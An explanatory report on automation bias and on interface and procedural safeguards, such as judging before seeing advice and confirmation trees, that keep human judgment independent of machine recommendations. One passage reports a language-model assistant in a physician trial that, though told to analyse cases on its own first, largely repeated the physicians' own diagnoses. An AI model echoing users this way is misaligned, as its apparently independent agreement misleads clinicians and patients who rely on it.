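# Interface and procedural designs that preserve independent human judgment when machines advise

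## What goes wrong when people decide with a machine's recommendation in view, and how is it measured?

A decision aid is a machine that examines a case and recommends an answer to a person, who makes the final decision. Radiologists use such aids to find tumours, pilots to diagnose faults in flight, fingerprint examiners to search databases for likely matches, and air-defence crews to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones. The arrangement depends on the person noticing when the machine is wrong, but people often fail to do so, even when the evidence against the machine is on the same screen. Researchers have documented this failure since the early 1990s. Designers have responded with interfaces and working procedures meant to keep the person's judgment independent. Some change when the recommendation appears, and others change what the person must do before acting on it.

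### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. The idea comes from research on airline cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it in *Automation Bias* (1998) as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

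A person can make either error only when better evidence is available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this a condition of automation bias. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows the bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available.

Anchoring is a related but broader effect in which a number or an answer that a person saw first pulls their own estimate towards it, whatever its source. A radiologist who sees the machine's rating before the image may study the image carefully and still give a rating too close to the machine's. Telling people to look harder is therefore a poor remedy for anchoring.

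In early aviation studies, most pilots followed automated systems that were wrong. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes later trials in which the crew-alerting display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of them still shut the engine down, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots they studied tended to "remember" expected cues that had never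 been there.

In an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates operate a simple flight simulator with gauges to watch and a map to follow. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid sometimes erred. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

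Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which the aid was silent, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. Any safeguard that removes the aid or persuades people to ignore it also loses this gain.

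Skitka's students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. They believed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Skitka's preferred explanation is that people use the aid to save effort, and the students who saw it as taking over responsibility for the gauges and map did make more errors of both kinds. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, lists workload and the difficulty of verification as causes alongside trust. People are more likely to accept a machine's answer when it is harder to check.

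### The aneurysm study

The effect seen with cockpit alerts in the 1990s persists with newer tools. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested it on radiologists looking for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. On ten of the scans, the software marked at least one false finding, usually a harmless loop or widening of a vessel. The readers did not know this. They had seen five sample cases, all correct, chosen to build their confidence in the tool, and were told to look at the software's marks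 before the original images.

The readers rated each segment of artery from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The table shows what happened to the segments the software had wrongly marked, as well as sensitivity (the share of real aneurysms found) and specificity (the share of patients without an aneurysm correctly cleared).

| Readers | Wrongly marked segments rated "certainly not present", without and with AI | Sensitivity per aneurysm, without and with AI | Specificity per patient, without and with AI |
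|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3%, 23.3% | 0.69, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0%, 46.7% | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 63.3%, 63.3% | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.88, 0.94 |

Only the residents' ratings changed by a statistically significant amount. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for the false findings 21 times with the software and 9 times without it, though their drop in specificity was not statistically significant. But they missed almost a third of the real aneurysms without the software and none with it. The software both helped and misled them, so measuring only one of these effects would misrepresent its value.

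These figures don't settle how much experience protects people, because each group had only three readers and thirty ratings of wrongly marked segments. A larger mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, reports that training was strongly protective (an odds ratio of 0.09), but its sample was small and worked with written case descriptions. Experience seems to reduce the problem, but how much varies a good deal between tasks, and a hospital could not rely on it as a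 safeguard.

Kim and colleagues tested only errors of commission, but they also observed conditions that could lead to errors of omission. Many readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. The study had more false findings per real one than Kim and colleagues would call representative, but false alarms also outnumber true ones in ordinary practice. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and the software detects 91.2% of them and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy patients, about 16 of every 100 scans will have a false alarm and about two will have a true one.

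### Why "the machine only advises" is not enough

Institutions often respond to these worries with a rule that the machine recommends and a human decides. Romeo and Conti note that European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both emphasise human oversight without dealing adequately with automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raises the same concern about military and national security uses. The rule establishes who is responsible for the decision, but not whether that person formed their own judgment. The record of the decision usually cannot show this either, because it looks the same whether the person agreed after careful thought or without thinking.

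Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people worked alone, some received a yes/no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation required less evidence before answering "present" than people working alone. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people working alone, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given the plain recommendation.

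Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. "Bias" is a little strong, because people working alone were very reluctant to answer "present", and a shift away from such an extreme standard isn't necessarily bad. Their claim that experts are just as susceptible rests on differences in task knowledge among lay participants. The narrower finding, that a recommendation can change the standard a person applies, still matters for oversight because an audit of accuracy alone will miss that change.

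Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways a person nominally in charge of a decision can fail to make it. In weak automation bias, which resembles negligence, the person never consults the contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person sees that evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its output as the higher authority. They argue that this deference undercuts the operator's duty to exercise judgment, which is the reason for having a human there. Requiring people to view the evidence would address the weak form but might not reduce the strong form.

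Incentives also encourage people to agree with the machine. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding, even one they doubted, for fear of legal repercussions. Another noted that referring doctors become uneasy at a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement. When people fear legal repercussions for disagreeing, and only disagreement has to be justified, an advisory system can become binding in practice without any change in its official status.

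Telling people to check a machine's directives does little to reduce errors. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every directive and added the word "Verify" to the directives that others received. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, nor did having a second crew member. Explicit training about commission and omission errors lowered the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

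There are five main alternatives to urging people to use their own judgment. A judge-first procedure has the person record a judgment before seeing the recommendation. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step meant to interrupt quick acceptance and make the person reason about the case. A display of uncertainty shows how likely the machine is to be wrong. Redundancy uses several aids or several people, each judging without seeing the others' judgments. Deliberate friction adds a delay, a confirmation or an extra step between the recommendation and the action.

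### Measuring whether a safeguard works

People can overrely on a machine by accepting its recommendation when it is wrong, or underrely on it by rejecting its recommendation when it is right. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it outperforms them. A safeguard may reduce overreliance by making people more suspicious of all of the machine's recommendations, which would increase underreliance.

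The goal is to improve discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, rather than to change people's general readiness to accept or reject them. The most familiar statistics do not isolate this ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported the rate of agreement with the machine. Accuracy does not show whether people accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones, and a high rate of agreement can result from good judgment or from accepting recommendations without judging them.

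Suppose that each case has a yes or no answer, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. The machine is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They make 72 correct acceptances and 8 correct rejections, for 80 right decisions in all. A safeguard then lowers acceptance to 80% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones. The last row of the table shows a better safeguard, which also lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 43% but keeps acceptance of right answers at 90%.

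| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers rejected | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 72 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Safeguard that lowers acceptance generally | 64 | 8.6 | 16 | 75.4 |
| Safeguard that improves discrimination | 72 | 8.6 | 8 | 83.4 |

Both safeguards cut overreliance from 12 cases to 8.6, so a researcher who reported only overreliance would rate them equally. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, can distinguish them. Benk and Miller use its standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), for judgments about their word puzzles, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to the acceptance of advice. For advice, H is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and F is the share of wrong ones they accept. Z converts each share into a position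 on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

Without a safeguard, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. With the safeguard that lowers acceptance generally, it is 0.84 − (−0.18), or 1.02, so discrimination barely changes. The criterion, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], moves from −0.77 to −0.33, which means that people are less ready to accept recommendations in general. In the last row of the table, d′ rises to 1.46.

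A safeguard that leaves discrimination unchanged may still be worth having. The general safeguard prevents 3.4 wrong acceptances and causes 8 additional wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.4 times (8 ÷ 3.4) as harmful as a wrong rejection, which is true in many settings. This threshold rises quickly as machines improve. If the machine were right in 95 cases out of 100 and people's acceptance rates shifted in the same way, the safeguard would prevent 0.85 wrong acceptances and cause 9.5 wrong rejections, raising the threshold to about 11.

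Giving every error of the same kind equal weight is also a simplification. Accepting a false aneurysm finding leads to an unnecessary scan, whereas accepting a false all-clear may lead to a preventable haemorrhage. The same friction might therefore be worthwhile for the machine's negative results but not for its positive ones.

The pair can be compared with the person alone, to see whether the machine helps, or with the machine alone, to see whether the person does. In the example, the machine alone scores 80, so people add nothing to its accuracy without the safeguard and reduce it with the safeguard. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) require a pair to beat the better of the person alone and the machine alone. They also identify a puzzle in the usual way of counting errors that the example reproduces. Without the safeguard, 12 of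 the 20 errors are wrong acceptances, which suggests that people accept too many recommendations, yet accepting all of them would have produced just as many right decisions.

Guo and colleagues compare the real pair with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the person's initial answer, the machine's answer and the details of the case. R is the rational decision-maker's score, R₀ is the better of the scores for the person alone and the machine alone, and B is the real pair's score. Rᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the machine exactly as often as the real people did when the two disagreed, but who picks the best cases in which to do so. The loss from following the machine too much or too little is (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), and the loss from poor discrimination between good and bad advice is (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀). With invented scores of R = 90, Rᵐ = 88, R₀ = 80 and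 B = 80, the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so making people more or less willing to accept advice can recover only a small part of what the pair is losing. They calculate the scores in payoffs, so more serious errors count for more.

Human-AI pairs have a mixed record against the stricter baseline, the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that pairs did better on average than people alone but worse than this baseline, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall shortfall when the analysis includes only studies from 2022–23. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, the best predictor of whether AI helped was who performed better alone. Pairs beat unaided people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but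 not where the person was. A safeguard may therefore look better when tested with a weak AI than with a strong one, because people lose less by disregarding a weak AI's advice.

Most of the finer measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. Raees and Papangelis describe two that many recent studies use. One is how often people who start out wrong switch to a correct recommendation, and the other is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the recommendation is incorrect. To obtain these measures, 20 of the 22 experiments in their review had participants decide first and see the advice afterwards. Much of this evidence on overreliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, which is itself one of the safeguards this report examines. When advice is concurrent, meaning that it appears together with the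 case, there is no initial judgment to record, so researchers have to estimate its influence by comparison with a separate group that worked without the machine.

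## Does it help to make people judge first and see the recommendation afterwards?

Having people answer before they see the advice is an easy safeguard to enforce, since software can simply show the advice on a second screen. Fingerprint examiners have worked under a version of it. The experimental support is weaker than the logic of the safeguard would suggest. When the machine is wrong, people who judge first form better initial judgments, but they can lose most of that advantage once they see the recommendation. When the machine is more accurate than the person, judging first may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

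### How the procedure works

In a judge-first procedure, the software hides the machine's output while the person examines the case and records a judgment, such as a yes or no, a probability or a list of diagnoses. The software then reveals the recommendation, and the person makes the final decision by keeping or revising that judgment.

The first two steps are meant to prevent anchoring and skipped analysis. People can't anchor on a number they haven't seen, and they can't fill in a blank field just by clicking "confirm". *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system that shows its estimate first. RisCanvi, used in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. An official then confirms or modifies the estimate, and a second person must validate any modification. Officials disagree with the system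 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials skip the analysis, but they can confirm an estimate without giving a judgment of their own.

The main risks come in the fourth step, because people may stick to an answer they have already recorded. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, point to several known causes, including reluctance to abandon work already done and a preference for evidence that fits an existing belief. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing it improved the outcome. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, so the procedure may take longer, or people may be tempted to leave their first answer unchanged.

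There is some direct evidence that people cling to their first answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, well short of the roughly 76% they had been told the AI achieved. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Switching less when more confident is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but these participants' confidence averaged 3.66 even though they got almost two thirds of the puzzles wrong.

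Delaying a machine's output seems to weaken its influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of Amazon products, then an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after the reviews themselves. The summary changed opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Weakening the machine's influence helps when the machine is wrong but does harm when it is right, and most of the experiments below involve this tradeoff.

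### From critiquing systems to "Who Goes First?"

Systems that advise after the user has made a judgment are older than current AI. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) explains that in a critiquing system, the user proposes a decision and the software then reviews it, pointing out risks and suggesting alternatives. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) evaluated the approach empirically. An earlier paper from the same group, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), reports a test in which medical technologists identified antibodies in four cases. Those with the critiquing system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than a control group. The control group had no decision support, so the result shows that a critic is better than no support, but not that it is better than the same expertise offered at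 the start.

In 2019, Green and Chen compared showing people an algorithm's estimate before and after they made their own. Participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were the most accurate. They did better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it, though Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal.

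*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists two standards besides accuracy that Green and Chen set for this kind of arrangement. People should judge their own performance and the algorithm's well enough to know when to use the algorithm, and they should use it without bias by race or gender. In a related experiment, Green and Chen found that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. Asking people to judge first could leave that pattern intact even if it makes estimates slightly more accurate on average.

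Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings and could then revise. The researchers favoured images on which earlier experts had disagreed, to make the task hard and any anchoring easier to detect.

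Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, the group that saw its findings from the start performed better, but only marginally, since that group also accepted more of the AI's errors. Judging first added no time. The order made little difference for findings critical to the animal's survival, which suggests that radiologists looked for those themselves either way.

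Radiologists who had judged first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Disagreement between two competent readers is a good reason to consult a third, but recording an answer first seems to have discouraged them from doing so.

The interface may have weakened the procedure because every answer started at "no" and only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist could therefore record a provisional "no" without considering the finding. The second step prevents skipped analysis only if the software requires the radiologist to enter an answer.

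### What wrong advice does to a right judgment

In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A simulated AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. One group recorded a judgment, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The other group did these tasks in reverse order, so everyone answered twice. The table gives the share of people who answered correctly in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

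| Answer | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer given when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row compares people who had never seen the wrong advice with people who had just seen it, so it measures the damage that wrong advice does and is weaker support for judging first than it looks. The second row is more relevant to a designer because it compares the groups after both had seen the advice. That difference was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 were right afterwards.

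Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's answer outright, compared with 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first. By subtraction, another 32 of those who judged first ended on "medium". The wrong advice mostly moved people from a correct answer to a noncommittal one, a shift that would not show up in a count of wrong recommendations accepted.

In the second experiment, 260 participants judged nine cases, rating the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of them. Agudo and colleagues also removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the right verdict should have been obvious. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for people who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong and the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were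 79.8 and 70.8. But after both groups had seen the AI's wrong assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases.

The benefit of seeing correct advice before judging is less clear. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw such advice first were right in both of the cases the AI had assessed correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. In the second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, the corresponding differences were small and not statistically significant. All the participants were laypeople, and the AI erred in a third of its cases. Even so, in both experiments, which used different samples and materials, wrong recommendations led some people to abandon correct judgments they had already recorded.

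### Three experiments on matching faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used a more accurate machine, a real face-recognition model whose recommendations were right in 92.5% of cases. Their online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport. Each of their three experiments compared concurrent advice with a form of delayed advice, and delay did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of them.

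In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the recommendation, and they did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed advice they had asked for more readily than advice that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they did better on the pairs the machine got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

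The second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the recommendation but withheld a score for how similar the two faces were until people requested it. They did so for 12.6% of pairs, and in those cases they were less likely to follow the recommendation. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for advice when they are undecided but ask for supporting information when they already doubt the advice. Neither experiment required an initial answer, so participants in the first experiment could glance at the faces and press the key immediately.

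In the third experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs alone, some with advice shown at the same time, and some before seeing any advice. In the judge-first condition, the recommendation appeared only if it contradicted the participant's answer, and the participant then answered again. The table converts the reported percentages into errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Concurrent advice | Judge first, advice only on disagreement |
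|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right recommendation | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same error as the machine, so saw no advice | none | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That describes the first experiment reasonably well, if missing out on correct advice counts as underreliance. But in the third, people rejected fewer correct recommendations when they judged first. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but their final answers matched the machine's errors more often, in 28 decisions per 1,000 compared with 21. In about a quarter of the cases that the machine got wrong, the person had independently made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement for the software to report.

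Hiding the machine's answer when it agrees with the person's saves time. Showing it would not have corrected the errors in these cases, because it would only have confirmed them. The judgments were independent in the sense that each was made without access to the other, but some pairs of faces mislead both people and machines, and judging first cannot help with errors of that kind.

People changed their answer in 44% of the cases where the machine contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues interpret this reluctance to switch as a sign of scepticism, but the comparison with concurrent advice is uneven. In the judge-first arrangement, people saw advice only on pairs where they had already reached the opposite conclusion, whereas concurrent advice also covered the many easy pairs on which everyone agreed. The evidence on wrong advice is also thin, because the machine was accurate and all the figures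 for wrong recommendations come from nine pairs of faces.

### Physicians working with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the order of judgment and advice on 70 US physicians, almost all of them in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they gave possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and the next steps. From the outset, 27 physicians used an assistant built on a version of GPT-4, a large language model, with custom instructions. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and kept or revised their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

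Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before judging scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82% after seeing it. The score without AI was 75%, which comes from the second group's initial answers, not from a separate control group. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so the observed difference of 3 does not show that the two orders are equally good. The confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to about 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which are the parts of the score that would affect a patient most directly. This was one of several secondary outcomes in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, so it needs confirmation. It fits the veterinary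 study, in which the machine was more accurate than the readers and early advice was also slightly more useful.

Physicians who judged first still gained a lot from reconsidering their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Clinging to first answers was evidently not a serious problem here, perhaps because the procedure required physicians to confirm or revise each answer after reading a critique of it. Those who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group, but the difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the analysis excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

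The trial is weakest as a test of independent judgment. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's output, and the AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points, so almost anything that led physicians to follow it would have raised their scores. The results show that early advice from a strong AI is useful on average, but they provide little evidence about cases where the AI is wrong, which are the reason for having physicians judge first.

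### When the machine sees the person's answer

Everett and colleagues also found that a judge-first procedure can make the machine's analysis less independent. Physicians in the judge-first group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering those answers. The facilitator suspected from the transcripts that it was not doing so, and the team checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group.

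In 48% of the sampled cases from the judge-first group, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the model had produced its analysis without seeing any physician's answer, it included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The team made this comparison after the fact, on a small sample from two cases, and used another language model to decide which items matched, but the difference is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

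Everett and colleagues relate the finding to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Researchers have linked sycophancy to training that rewards the responses human evaluators prefer, since evaluators may prefer responses that agree with them.

When a machine sometimes repeats a person's answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and a machine on 85%, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the machine instead repeats the physician's answer in half of all cases, that figure falls to about 83%. The machine also matches 57.5% of the physician's wrong answers, up from 15%. A physician who doesn't know about the repetition will still treat agreement as strong confirmation.

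The overlap also makes the two orders harder to compare. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first received one based on the case alone, while those who judged first received one influenced by their own answers. Some of the apparent advantage of seeing the AI first may therefore come from receiving a better analysis, and the trial cannot separate this from the effect of order on the physicians.

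The person's judgment and the machine's analysis therefore each need protection from the other, and the trial shows that an instruction to the model is not enough. The software can have the model analyze the case alone and save the result before the model sees the person's answer. The image-reading systems in the veterinary and face-matching studies already work without the person's answer, because they receive only the images. A critiquing system has to see the answer to comment on it. Designers who want both an independent opinion and a critique can have the software save the opinion first, then request the critique separately.

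### What changes and what does not

Judging first reliably produces a judgment that the machine has not influenced, but it is much less certain to improve the final decision. In the veterinary study, it made radiologists less ready to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the third face-matching experiment, it made people more ready to agree. Across all participants, final answers there matched 96% of the machine's right outputs and 38% of its wrong ones when people judged first, compared with 94% and 28% with concurrent advice. Judging first made people no better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for concurrent advice.

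The two procedures differed in what happened after people saw the recommendation. The veterinary radiologists could ignore the AI's findings and move on, and they mostly did. The face-matching participants had to answer again after a message that contradicted them, and they changed their answer almost half the time. How strongly people hold to a first judgment seems to depend a good deal on what they have to do next, so requiring them to judge first still leaves an important design choice open.

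A procedure that weakens the machine's influence is harder to justify the more accurate the machine is. An uninfluenced human judgment is worth more when the person and the machine are closer in ability, or when the machine's accuracy is unknown in the setting where it is used.

Recording the first judgment is also useful whatever the person's final answer, because an auditor can then see whether the person assessed the case and how often the machine changed their mind. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, two thirds of the people who judged first recorded the right answer before seeing the wrong advice. After they had a chance to revise, the number of correct answers had fallen by about a third. A procedure that stored both answers and passed cases where they differed to someone else could still have used the correct answers that were lost.

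## What should happen when the person and the machine, judging separately, disagree?

In a judge-first procedure, the person who made the initial judgment also settles any disagreement with the machine, and may abandon a correct judgment or keep a wrong one. An alternative is to record both answers separately and apply a fixed rule when they differ. The rule can be to bring in another person or not to act.

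### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a rule in which a person and a machine first judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. Either way, at least one person reached the final answer without the machine's influence.

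For yes/no questions, the rule's accuracy follows from two numbers: pH, the chance that a person is right, and pAI, the chance that the machine is right. The simplest version assumes that both people are equally accurate and that all errors are independent. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways, one for each term of the formula:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

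In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong, but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the machine and the second person are right.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to 0.826, so the tree is more accurate than either alone. It needs the second person whenever exactly one of the first two answers is right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so the average case takes 1.38 people. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be right 78.4% of the time and take an average of 2.42 people per case.

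The tree loses its advantage over the machine if the machine is much more accurate than the people. In this example, the machine is right in 63% of disagreements (0.24 ÷ 0.38) and the second person in 70%, so asking the second person improves accuracy. If the machine's accuracy were about 84.5%, it would also be right in 70% of disagreements, and the tree would be no more accurate than the machine alone. Above that level, the tree is less accurate than the machine alone.

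Berger and colleagues found this shortfall in all six datasets they examined, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was still 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

The tree is least accurate when the machine is wrong, because both people must then be right to overrule it. Accuracy in those cases is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with 0.70 for one unaided person. In 6% of all cases in the example, the first person and the machine make the same mistake, so the second person never sees the case.

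### Compared with showing people the advice

Most of the same researchers compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*. They used ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the likelihood of rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of answers from people who had worked without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

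The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points, though the uncertainty interval included zero in four of them. Even when the advice came with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

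The two approaches differed most in how they settled disagreements. The table shows how often each reached the right answer when the AI contradicted the first person.

| When the AI contradicted the person | Person who saw the advice was finally right | Second person in the tree was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. By these figures, the tree gained about 7.8 points from the first group (21 × 0.37) and lost about 4.3 from the second (13 × 0.33).

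*Beyond AI advice* explains the difference with signal detection theory. It replaces the second person in the tree's formula with the first person's response to contrary advice:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − F) + (1 − pH)·pAI·H

H and F are again the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accept, but here only in cases where the AI contradicts the person. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. With each study's own values, the formula correctly predicted the more accurate approach in 37 of 41 comparisons. The researchers conclude that people who receive advice are poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and also accept too few recommendations.

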